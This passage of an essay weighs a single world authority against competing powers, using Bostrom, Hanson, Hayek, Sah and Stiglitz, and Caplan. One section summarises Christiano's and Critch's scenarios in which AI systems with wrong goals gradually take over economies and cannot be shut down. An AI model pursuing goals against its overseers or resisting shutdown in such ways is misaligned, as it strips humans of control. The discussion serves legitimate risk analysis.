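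Bostrom also describes a danger that coordination wouldn't remove. An experiment might carry a risk so well hidden that even a united humanity would decide to go ahead. A singleton would make the same mistake, so the hypothesis supports a singleton only to the extent that the black balls are ones a united world would refuse to use.

### Many hands on the trigger

Much of this argument rests on a calculation. Suppose 100 actors could each destroy civilisation, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so over a given period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, each actor's chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

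The actors need not be malicious. If many scientists must each judge whether to publish a weapon design, whoever most underestimates the harm effectively makes the decision. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. As the number of people who can act alone increases, it becomes almost certain that someone will.

The 63 percent figure assumes that the actors behave independently. If all 100 relied on the same faulty warning system and would act only when it gave a false alarm, the total could stay near 1 percent, because they would all act on the same occasion or not at all. A single state can also contain more than one such actor. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch them several ranks down. During the August 1991 coup,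 the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. A singleton with 100 generals who could each start a catastrophe alone would face the same 63 percent risk as a world of 100 such states. It would reduce that risk only by taking the weapons away or by controlling the generals.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or computer hacking allowed ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as many people in the technology industry were saying. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar and found nuclear bombs roughly level with the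 AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

This is good evidence against a steady slide towards easy mass destruction, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which might arrive without any trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would know almost nothing of fire, so they would have no record of earlier fires to warn them. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen suggests a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such discoveries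 are extremely unlikely, and thinks many debates about catastrophic risk rest on a basic disagreement over whether the Friendly or the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true.

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Bostrom says almost nothing about the possible downsides of stronger governance, on the ground that people already know them well. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should look equally hard for new harms. He fears that extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, because for each one that supports more government, someone can invent another that supports less. This seems a fair criticism of any attempt to argue directly from the hypothesis for a singleton. Bostrom doesn't attempt that, since he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

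### Prudent banks that fail together

Competitors can also raise the risk that they all fail together while each lowers its own risk of failing. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues modelled this among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they end up with similar assets, and a shock that ruins one may ruin them all in a common-cause failure.

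A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose there are two banks and two independent assets. Each year an asset has an 18 percent chance of losing 40 percent of its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 80 percent. A bank fails if it loses at least 40 percent of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 20 percent of the time, and both fail together 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent of the time. If both banks instead put half their money in each asset, they fail together whenever either asset loses 80 percent or both lose 40 percent. The chance of that is (1 − 0.98²) + 0.18², or 7.2 percent. Spreading their money cuts each bank's risk of failure by almost two thirds but nearly doubles the chance that both fail.

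In this example, exactly one of the specialised banks fails 32 percent of the time, whereas diversified banks never fail alone. Diversification does more harm than good only if losing both banks is more than ten times as costly as losing one. Beale and colleagues argue that costs do grow disproportionately with the number of failures, because an economy can absorb isolated failures but struggles when many banks fail at once. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the resulting dilemma, that making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous.

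No bank has a reason to accept a higher risk of its own failure so that the whole system is safer. A regulator could require the banks to differ, and a single owner of both might make them differ without being told to. But the regulator would have to recognise which similarities are dangerous. It also would not need to be a singleton, since an ordinary national regulator can set such rules.

### AI systems that nobody steers

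In the banking example, people can at least change the rules after a crash, but two accounts of advanced AI describe a failure after which they couldn't. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that a society that relies on machine learning might slowly lose what it can't measure, because machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure. Like competitive economies and ecosystems, training might also produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. These could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. Christiano thinks failure would take these forms rather than the familiar one, in which one malicious machine suddenly overpowers humanity.

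In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. Suppose they have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers and have no alternative to relying on them. Together these workers are much more powerful than humanity. If the machines count as "people", almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose taking the work back.

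Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. In the scenario in his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

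Critch retells the story in several versions that all end the same way. In one, engineers are replaced before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand better reports. In the last, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind countries with laxer ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant: if someone distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Repairing or closing one company would likewise leave the pressure on all the others. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems with better goals.

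Christiano doubts that competition could produce this result if the machines really served their owners. Shareholders need oxygen, so a faithful AI manager would warn them and work hard to secure it, and keeping people alive would cost an advanced economy very little. He suspects the machines in the story have the wrong goals. Critch answers that faithfulness comes in degrees. Each board might tell its AI manager to stop consulting it because the meetings slow the company down, even while wishing that other boards wouldn't do the same.

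If the disaster happens because the boards fail to agree, a singleton might prevent it by slowing every company at once. But if the cause is machines with the wrong goals, a singleton that relied on the same machines would have the same fault, and no rival would be left to oppose it.

### Could treaties do the same work?

The powers cannot escape the arms race in the table if they play it only once. If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to punish the other later. Suppose each power holds back until the other arms, and then arms in every later round. Suppose also that after every round there is a probability d of another. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). Arming now brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. So two powers can keep the peace without a ruler if each can see what the other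 is doing and expects the relationship to continue.

A safe first strike removes this protection, because the victim can't retaliate in the next round. But new technology can restore it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines, and many strategists believe this made a first strike much less tempting. Inspections can help too, especially if the powers arm mainly out of fear. If arming against a peaceful rival were worth only 2.5 in the table, each power would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so, and reliable information might be enough to keep both from arming.

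States have solved some global problems by treaty, as when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. They have done less well with nuclear weapons. The superpowers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, although everyone accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom takes this as a warning that agreement may come too slowly. Negotiations can last for decades, while a dangerous discovery in biology might leave only days between publication and use. A treaty against the resulting weapon also fails if one important country stays out.

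Bostrom's argument calls for an authority narrower than a world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, control the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst shared problems, but states could still disagree about everything else. He allows that either a dominant superpower or strong multilateral institutions could supply it. If those institutions could disarm any state that defied them, they would come close to being a singleton, and it would matter a great deal whether anyone could hold them to their limited purpose. He also recommends more modest steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone. These steps would need no world authority, but they would protect against only some of the dangers.

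The powers would also have to get through their current rivalry before a singleton could protect them from it. To create one by agreement, each would have to give up far more independence than an arms treaty requires.

Hanson raised a related worry in 2008, when he and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project might quickly outgrow the rest of the world. In his post *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that expecting a fight for total victory can cause one, because each side prepares for it. Yudkowsky defended the idea of a singleton in his reply, *Singletons Rule OK*. They were partly arguing about different things, since a singleton might be desirable even if racing to create one is dangerous.

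In the model of repeated meetings, the value of arming while the other side holds back might rise from 4 to 10 if the winner of the race expects to rule permanently. The powers would then keep the peace only if d were at least 7/8, compared with 1/2 before. The prospect of a singleton could therefore break treaties that would otherwise have held.

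## The case that rivals contain each other's errors

The rivalry that drives arms races can also limit the damage when one power makes a bad mistake. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton could solve coordination problems, describes five ways this can happen. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. They may also invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate, technology from elsewhere may reach those who stay, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. He concludes that a bad singleton would have none of these protections, because they all depend on other states.

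### Overtaking and invasion

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One adopts a policy that stops its growth, while the other grows by 2 percent a year. After 50 years the second economy is 2.7 times as large as the first, so the share of their joint output produced under the bad policy has fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent. After a century it is 12 percent. The error matters less to the world as a whole, even though nobody has corrected it. This does little to help people in the stagnant country unless falling behind also pressures their rulers to change the policy.

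Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, that competition between governments helps limit their errors. Governments compete for businesses, investment and productive workers, which makes it harder for them to tax and regulate too heavily and rewards those that find better policies. His examples of successful innovators are Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and the "Asian Tigers" more recently. The pressure is probably weaker on rulers who live off oil revenue, or who would rather rule a poor country than lose power in a rich one.

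Overtaking also favours whatever makes a state rich or strong, which may not be good for its people, as the spread of early farming showed. Somin opposes the 15 percent minimum tax on multinational firms proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, because it would suppress competition between tax systems. A supporter of the tax could call that competition a coordination problem, in which each government cuts taxes for fear that firms will go elsewhere. Who is right depends partly on whether governments would otherwise tax too much or too little.

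A singleton would have no competitor to measure itself against. If growth stopped everywhere, rulers and people might think stagnation was normal, because they could not see another country growing at 2 percent.

Invasion can remove a regime that its own people are too weak to overthrow. Somin cites Nazi Germany as an example. But the neighbours must be strong enough to win, have a reason to fight, and replace the regime with something better. The war must also do less damage than the regime would have done. The war that removed the Nazis killed tens of millions of people, and nuclear weapons have since made some states much more dangerous to invade. The better-governed side also sometimes loses, and invasion then spreads the worse government's errors.

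The threat of foreign intervention might restrain governments even without a war. Somin notes that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Bashar Assad in Syria used weapons of mass destruction against opponents at home, and argues that fear of outsiders limits such attacks to some degree. A world government with the only nuclear weapons would have no outsiders to fear, and he suggests that a tyrannical one might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. But fear of outsiders can be a weak restraint, since Hussein and Assad used the weapons anyway.

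A world government might begin as a democracy. Somin imagines one with a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37 percent. That is actually the chance that it stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the risk is about 63 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and he guesses that the chance of worldwide totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is far below half. But the corrected figure makes his comparison clearer. If 100 separate democracies each ran the same risk independently, about 37 would stay democratic throughout the century. They could take in refugees and oppose the dictatorships, whereas if a world government fell, there would be no democracy outside it to do so.

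### Emigration, technology and example

Emigration requires no army, and each household can do it on its own. Somin calls it voting with your feet and thinks it is in some ways better than voting at the ballot box. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. But a family decides for itself where to live, so it has a strong reason to learn about its options.

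To leave, people need a government that lets them out, another that lets them in, and enough money for the journey. Many people who would like to move today can't find a country that will admit them. Emigration also helps those who leave more than those who stay. It leads rulers to correct the original error only if they mind losing workers and taxpayers, and it can make them safer by removing their most determined opponents.

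Somin concedes that a world government might increase this kind of choice by removing national borders, so that people could move freely between regions with different local laws. He doubts it would, since many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. Free movement also wouldn't help anyone escape a decision that the world government imposed on every region.

Imported technology can help people who cannot leave and whose government refuses to reform. If a country's laboratories fail to develop a vaccine, it can buy one from abroad, provided that one exists, the government allows it in, and local doctors can use it. But foreign technology may also keep a bad government in power by relieving shortages that the government caused, and dangerous inventions spread by the same routes as useful ones. A singleton would have no foreign laboratories to draw on, so if its science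 ministry wrongly banned a line of research, nobody elsewhere would continue it.

A good example leads to reform only if people hear about it, believe they could copy what made it succeed, and have enough power to try. Somin credits the example of the West with an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and thinks democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire the same in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s. Such claims are hard to test because much else was changing at the time. Subjects of a singleton could still compare their lives with the past, or with other regions if the singleton let regions differ, but they couldn't see how people lived under another supreme authority.

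These five processes are not separate safeguards, because a government with nuclear weapons, closed borders and strict censorship can block invasion, emigration and example all at once. Its rivals may still overtake it and some of their technology may still get in, but a determined government can survive both for a long time.

### What a central authority can know

Bostrom's processes begin after somebody has made a mistake. An older argument from economics implies that a central authority would make more mistakes of certain kinds. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge consists of short-lived facts about particular places. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Each person's knowledge of such facts is incomplete and often contradicts what others believe.

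A planning office could ask everyone to report, but it would have to turn the reports into statistics. Statistics group together things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change, so the office would constantly need new reports.

Prices solve part of this problem without anyone collecting the facts. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises and its users economise, although most of them don't know that a mine has closed. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, so people who have never bought tin adjust too. Hayek says goods keep flowing because of countless adjustments like these, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". In effect, the market has a good deal of redundancy that nobody planned.

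Hayek was attacking central economic planning, which is not the same as a single supreme government. He says a planner would have to find some way to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", and a singleton could do that by leaving markets alone. He also concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though somebody has to choose them well. His argument is therefore strong against a singleton that tries to run every farm and much weaker against one that only bans dangerous weapons.

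Advances in AI have reopened the question of how much a centre can know. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and let the headquarters process far more of it. The paper models a headquarters with two local managers. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, the business does better when they own the equipment they work with, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort.

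Once the knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to do better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value the manager could still realise alone. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when λ exceeds 1.6, meaning that joint direction raises the value by more than 60 percent. If the headquarters can keep track of only one of the two branches, the threshold doubles to 3.2. More processing power therefore strengthens the case for central control.

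Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for two exceptions. Machines may do badly in rare situations for which they have little data, and local decisions may be especially valuable in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly. Both exceptions matter here because a shock that threatens systemic breakdown is likely to be both rare and turbulent. A central authority might run the world better than local managers in ordinary years but worse during such a shock.

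*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's reply to their paper, observes that AI could move knowledge the other way. For example, a restaurant owner might do forecasting that once required a large company's head office. Goldfarb adds that giving everyone such tools would also spread the means to launch cyberattacks and build advanced weapons. Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares centralised and decentralised methods in a simulation, but doesn't yet require either to discover knowledge scattered among many people, which was Hayek's main concern.

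### One approval or two

Two societies with equally able decision-makers can make different mistakes because they combine decisions differently. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of deciding whether a project, such as a factory, a law or a line of research, goes ahead. In a hierarchy, every evaluator must approve the project. In a polyarchy, the evaluators act independently and one approval is enough.

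If two evaluators each approve a project independently with probability p, a hierarchy of the two approves it with probability p². A polyarchy of the two rejects it only if both reject it, so it approves with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). Suppose each evaluator accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones.

| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
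| **One evaluator** | 80% | 30% |
| **Hierarchy of two** | 64% | 9% |
| **Polyarchy of two** | 96% | 51% |

A polyarchy gives good ideas another chance when one evaluator misses them. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives the example of photocopying. When the technology became feasible, almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it, but Xerox did. An industry with only one company might well have turned it down.

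But the polyarchy also accepts more than five times as many bad projects. The two arrangements differ only when the evaluators disagree, which happens with 32 percent of good projects and 42 percent of bad ones. Suppose there are 100 projects of each kind, and that each good one gains 1 unit and each bad one loses 1. The hierarchy gains 64 − 9, or 55 units, and the polyarchy gains 96 − 51, or 45. The polyarchy does better if a good project gains at least a third more than a bad one loses. That may be true of many inventions, since a success can benefit the whole world while a failure harms only its backers. But if a bad project loses 10 units, the hierarchy loses 26 units overall and the polyarchy loses 414. And if one bad project could end civilisation, the harm from accepting 51 percent of bad projects instead of 9 percent outweighs almost anything the polyarchy could gain from good ones.

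Adding evaluators makes the contrast more extreme. With ten, a polyarchy accepts 97 percent of bad projects because any one evaluator can approve them, the same problem that arises when any one of many actors can trigger a disaster. A hierarchy of ten accepts only about 6 bad projects in a million, but it also rejects 89 percent of good ones. Some of those might be defences against disasters, so extreme caution is dangerous too.

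These figures treat a project as something that happens once for the whole society, but governments usually apply a policy only at home. If two powers, each with one evaluator, consider the same bad policy, both adopt it 9 percent of the time, which is how often a singleton with two stages of review would impose it on everyone. In another 42 percent of cases only one power adopts it, so people can compare the results, and some of the victims may be able to leave. If the policy is good, both powers adopt it 64 percent of the time, again the same as the singleton, and in another 32 percent only one adopts it and the other can copy. So for purely local policies, two rivals are no more likely than this singleton to ruin the whole world and are more likely to find what works, though they have more local failures. But if the project is a virus that could escape from a laboratory and spread everywhere,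 one approval endangers everyone, and the chance that at least one power approves it is 51 percent.

Evaluators may also adjust their standards to the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz show that evaluators who choose their own standards tend to be stricter in a polyarchy, because nobody will recheck what they approve and because some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere. If half of all projects are good, only 22 percent of those that one evaluator has rejected are good. Evaluators in a hierarchy can be less strict because somebody else will check. In one case that Sah and Stiglitz work out in full, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half of the available projects are good, whereas with fixed standards a worse set of projects counted against it. This helps the case for rivals, but only where each power suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, because a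 government has much less reason to be strict about a risk that falls mainly on foreigners.

A singleton could also decide by majority instead of requiring unanimity. If three evaluators judge each project, a majority vote accepts about 90 percent of good projects and 22 percent of bad ones. On the same 200 projects, with gains and losses of 1, that yields 68 units, more than either arrangement of two evaluators. Sah finds that the best voting rule becomes stricter as the available projects get worse. In this example, unanimity among the three also does better than a majority once a bad project loses about twice what a good one gains. A singleton could therefore use a majority vote for railways and require unanimity for dangerous experiments. Rival powers can't do this so easily, because a majority of them may be unable to stop one determined to go ahead. However, the singleton's evaluators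 would have to judge independently even though they all worked for the same authority.

When a project needs every rival's cooperation, any one of them can block it, as any level of a hierarchy can. Somin thinks such deadlock among the great powers is as likely to do good as harm, since some of the schemes it stops would have made things worse.

### When containment works

Rivals can contain an error only if it stays mostly within the society that made it and leaves enough of the world intact for others to help or take over. A bad pension law usually meets the first condition, but a plague may not. Sah compares a society with a sum of money divided among investment managers who work independently. Suppose each manager is equally likely to gain 50 percent or lose 30 percent. The average result is a 10 percent gain whether there is one manager or four. But if the society can't recover from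 losing more than a quarter of its wealth, one manager ruins it half the time. Four managers with a quarter of the money each ruin it only when all four lose, which happens 1 time in 16. Sah argues that centralised societies' results vary more, so they are more likely to fall below a level from which recovery is hard. He doesn't claim that they do worse on average, and he allows that they may benefit from coordination and economies of scale.

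The managers protect each other only if they choose differently. If all four buy the same shares, the risk of ruin returns to one half. Likewise, if two evaluators always agree, a hierarchy and a polyarchy both accept 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, exactly as one evaluator would. Independent governments can come to resemble each other without agreeing to, for example by relying on the same economic theory or buying equipment from the same supplier.

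Successful imitation makes rivals more alike too. Copying a neighbour is one way a society escapes its own mistakes, but it also spreads any hidden flaw in the neighbour's methods. The outcome depends on whether the flaw shows before the copying is complete. Suppose one of ten powers adopts a farming method that raises harvests at once but ruins the soil after 30 years. If one more power copies it every 3 years, all ten are using it by year 27, before anyone has seen the damage. If one more copies it only every 10 years, just three are using it when the first fields fail, and the others still have good soil and a reason to keep their old methods.

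## The case that an order without rivals decays

A society can fail without making any single ruinous mistake if it slowly loses the ability to adapt. In *Will World Government Rot?*, an essay on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson says he thinks this could happen to a world government. He accepts that global governance can increase trade, prevent wars between states and deal with shared problems such as climate change, but he thinks earlier writers neglected this gradual loss of adaptability, which he calls rot.

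### What grows and what decays

According to Hanson, biospheres and industries with many different firms keep accumulating innovations, while organisms, software, legal codes, firms and empires tend to decay. The things that decay are often parts of something that grows, as organisms are parts of a biosphere and firms are parts of an industry. Hanson suggests that most species may also decay slowly, because they have adapted to stable surroundings. The few that have faced varied and changing surroundings stay flexible, and they make up for the decay of the rest.

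Hanson adds that industries innovate much less when a few firms dominate them, or when regulators around the world impose the same intrusive rules. His example is nuclear power, where he says strong regulation has greatly raised costs. He asks whether global governance is more like an open industry or an ageing firm, but does not answer.

The Earth's biosphere counts against the view that external rivals are essential. It has none, but it keeps changing because the species inside it compete and some die out. By analogy, a singleton might avoid much decay by letting the firms, cities and regions inside it fail and replace each other. It couldn't replace its own top agency this way, so how much decay it avoided would depend largely on how many of society's functions need that agency itself to adapt.

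Decay might also occur without a singleton. Hanson observes that policies on medicine, finance, schools and aviation have already converged across much of the world. He thinks this is plausibly because policy-makers belong to an international elite and don't like to stray far from its consensus. If every state copies the same policies, having many states does little to prevent decay.

### How successive changes tie a system together

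Hanson describes how decay happens most fully for software. Programmers try to build a large program from modules, parts they can alter separately. As customers want new features and the hardware changes, programmers make haphazard alterations that leave one module dependent on the details of another. Each later change then affects more modules and costs more, so they make fewer changes. They can "refactor" the program by tidying its overall structure, but this helps only for a time, so they eventually replace most large systems.

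A simple model shows how the work needed to change a program can climb suddenly. Suppose that each change to a module forces r further changes elsewhere on average, and that each of those forces r more. One intended change then requires 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), changes in total. That is 2 changes if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the repairs never end. So if r rises steadily, the extra work grows slowly enough at first that programmers hardly notice it, then much faster. Refactoring lowers r, but the next hasty changes raise it again.

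Hanson thinks legal systems also become more complex, more interdependent and harder to change. He offers no measurements for law, and complexity alone doesn't show decay, since a country with aircraft and patents needs rules that ancient Rome didn't. His example of legal refactoring is the emperor Justinian's simpler and better-organised Roman code, which Napoleon later adapted and spread across Europe. European conquests then carried it around the world.

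This history gives some support to each side. Justinian could reorganise the law because he ruled the people it applied to, whereas rival states that wanted to simplify their treaties would all have to agree. But the code reached most of the world through conquest by competing powers. If a singleton failed to reform its own law, there would be no outside conqueror, as Napoleon was, to impose a better one.

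### Could a singleton rebuild itself?

The owners of a software program can replace it from outside. They can keep the old version running while they write a new one, or buy a competitor's. A singleton would have to rebuild its institutions from inside, with the help of people whose jobs depended on the old ones. That is possible, since countries do write new constitutions, but countries can study foreign constitutions first, and if the new one fails, other countries can send aid or take in refugees.

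A singleton could recover some of these advantages by trying a new kind of court or tax office in one region before adopting it everywhere. Testing a new top agency would be harder, because a trial in which the old agency could still overrule the new one wouldn't show how the new one would behave when nobody could overrule it.

Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global governance very simple and modular, with few dependencies. Having fewer functions does reduce the number of possible dependencies. An agency with 10 functions has 45 pairs of functions that might come to depend on each other, while one with 100 has 4,950. This favours a singleton that only prevents wars and controls the most dangerous technologies over one that also runs schools and farms.

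It is difficult to keep a global authority small. Caplan discusses a world environmental agency in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He expects that an agency powerful enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects so much of the economy. An authority over dangerous technologies might grow in the same way, because laboratories, universities and computer networks all have some connection with weapons.

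### What happens to ageing firms

Firms provide more data than legal codes or empires, because thousands of them appear and disappear within a few decades. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly listed North American firms from 1950 to 2009. It found that a firm's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age, and that about half disappeared within ten years. If firms decayed with age as organisms do, older firms should have disappeared at a higher rate.

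However, most of these disappearances were not failures in the ordinary sense. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent, and bankruptcies and liquidations together for only 8 percent. Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, found that the risks of financial failure and takeover both fell with age among American listed firms from 1978 to 2009. For a firm with average characteristics, the yearly risk of financial failure fell from 2.66 percent at age 5 to 1.99 percent at age 25, and the yearly risk of takeover fell from 4.77 percent to 3.85 percent.

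The average risk that a firm disappears can fall with age even if no firm becomes safer, because weak firms disappear first. Suppose half of all firms have a 15 percent chance of disappearing each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average starts at 10 percent and falls to about 6 percent after 20 years, when most of the weak firms have gone. Loderer and Waelchli checked for this with a statistical model that allows for hidden differences between firms, and the risks still fell with age.

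They suggest that older firms fail less often because they have learned from experience, built up reputations and found it easier to borrow. They also suggest that takeovers fall with age because older firms have fewer opportunities to grow, which makes them less attractive to buyers. Their earlier paper, *Firm Age and Performance* (2009), found that as firms age, their costs rise and their profitability, growth, investment and research decline. Firms therefore seem to decay in Hanson's sense, even though age doesn't make them more likely to disappear.

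*Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities* offers a theory of why this happens. After a firm goes public, it adopts formal procedures to run its existing business efficiently, and these leave it less able to find new opportunities. The theory also implies that investor monitoring and the threat of takeover make a firm's market value fall faster relative to its assets. If so, outside pressure doesn't always keep an organisation adaptable, and some kinds may push it to perfect what it already does.

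A singleton would face no risk of takeover. A firm that kept the risks of a 25-year-old firm would have about a 5 percent chance of surviving as an independent firm for another 50 years. If nobody could buy it and its other risks stayed the same, its chance would be about 37 percent, even if it had become no better at its work.

### Rulers without an outside threat

Hanson expects weaker external competition to affect how rulers behave as well as how easily institutions adapt. Political factions would be freer to fight each other and to seek rents, which are gains from privilege or power rather than from useful production. Governments would also be freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

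Suppose officials could steal 10 billion dollars a year from the defence budget. If the country has a hostile neighbour, the theft would add 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of losing a war, and defeat would cost the officials 400 billion. Their expected loss of 20 billion a year exceeds what they would steal. Without the neighbour, that expected loss disappears, and only honesty or the fear of prosecution protects the money. Similarly, a government that finds a general's complaints about faulty rifles annoying still has reason to listen if it could be invaded.

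The evidence from firms is mixed. *Firm Age and Performance* found larger boards, higher CEO pay and poorer governance in older firms. Loderer and Waelchli took this as support for the idea that rent-seeking spreads with age. But their 2013 paper reported little evidence that managers of older firms served themselves at the owners' expense. On most measures, those managers had put up fewer takeover defences than managers of younger firms.

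External enemies can also help rulers entrench themselves. Caplan quotes George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states in perpetual conflict "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". A reader commenting on Caplan's summary of his chapter at Econlib (2005) argued that a would-be world despot would lack a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for extraordinary powers. This objection is reasonable, but a despot might use an internal enemy instead, as Stalin often did. Losing rivals removes both a restraint on rulers and one of their pretexts, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether courts, elections and a free press already restrain them.

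### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's chapter is about governments that tried to remake human nature and control almost every part of life. The main ones didn't last long, but he argues that they could have. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes became milder under later leaders. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

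Poor performance doesn't explain these changes, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Caplan concludes that the new leaders could have continued the old policies but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

He thinks the main reason they changed their minds was probably that freer countries existed. Senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then fall behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers could remove it at little risk to themselves.

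A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to envy or fall behind. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime".

Caplan admits that this argument rests on very few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. Research on a wider group of autocracies seems at first to contradict him about succession. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when a leader left any other way, such as through a coup or a civil war.

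Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of ruler who dies in office. Writing on Good Authority, a political science website, the two researchers report that these rulers had been in power for 16 years on average, compared with 7 for those who left by other means, so their regimes may have been stronger to begin with. The Communist Party also stayed in power after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, so both cases would count as survivals. But Caplan's point is that the party later governed differently, so the effect of succession may be more to soften a regime than to end it.

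Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 at 5 percent. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. He says these are guesses, and they conflict with his statement elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance of more than half, and world government means a single country, the overall risk should be more than half of 25 percent, or 12.5 percent. An overall risk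 of 5 percent allows at most a 20 percent chance that only one country will remain.

### A competent government with harmful goals

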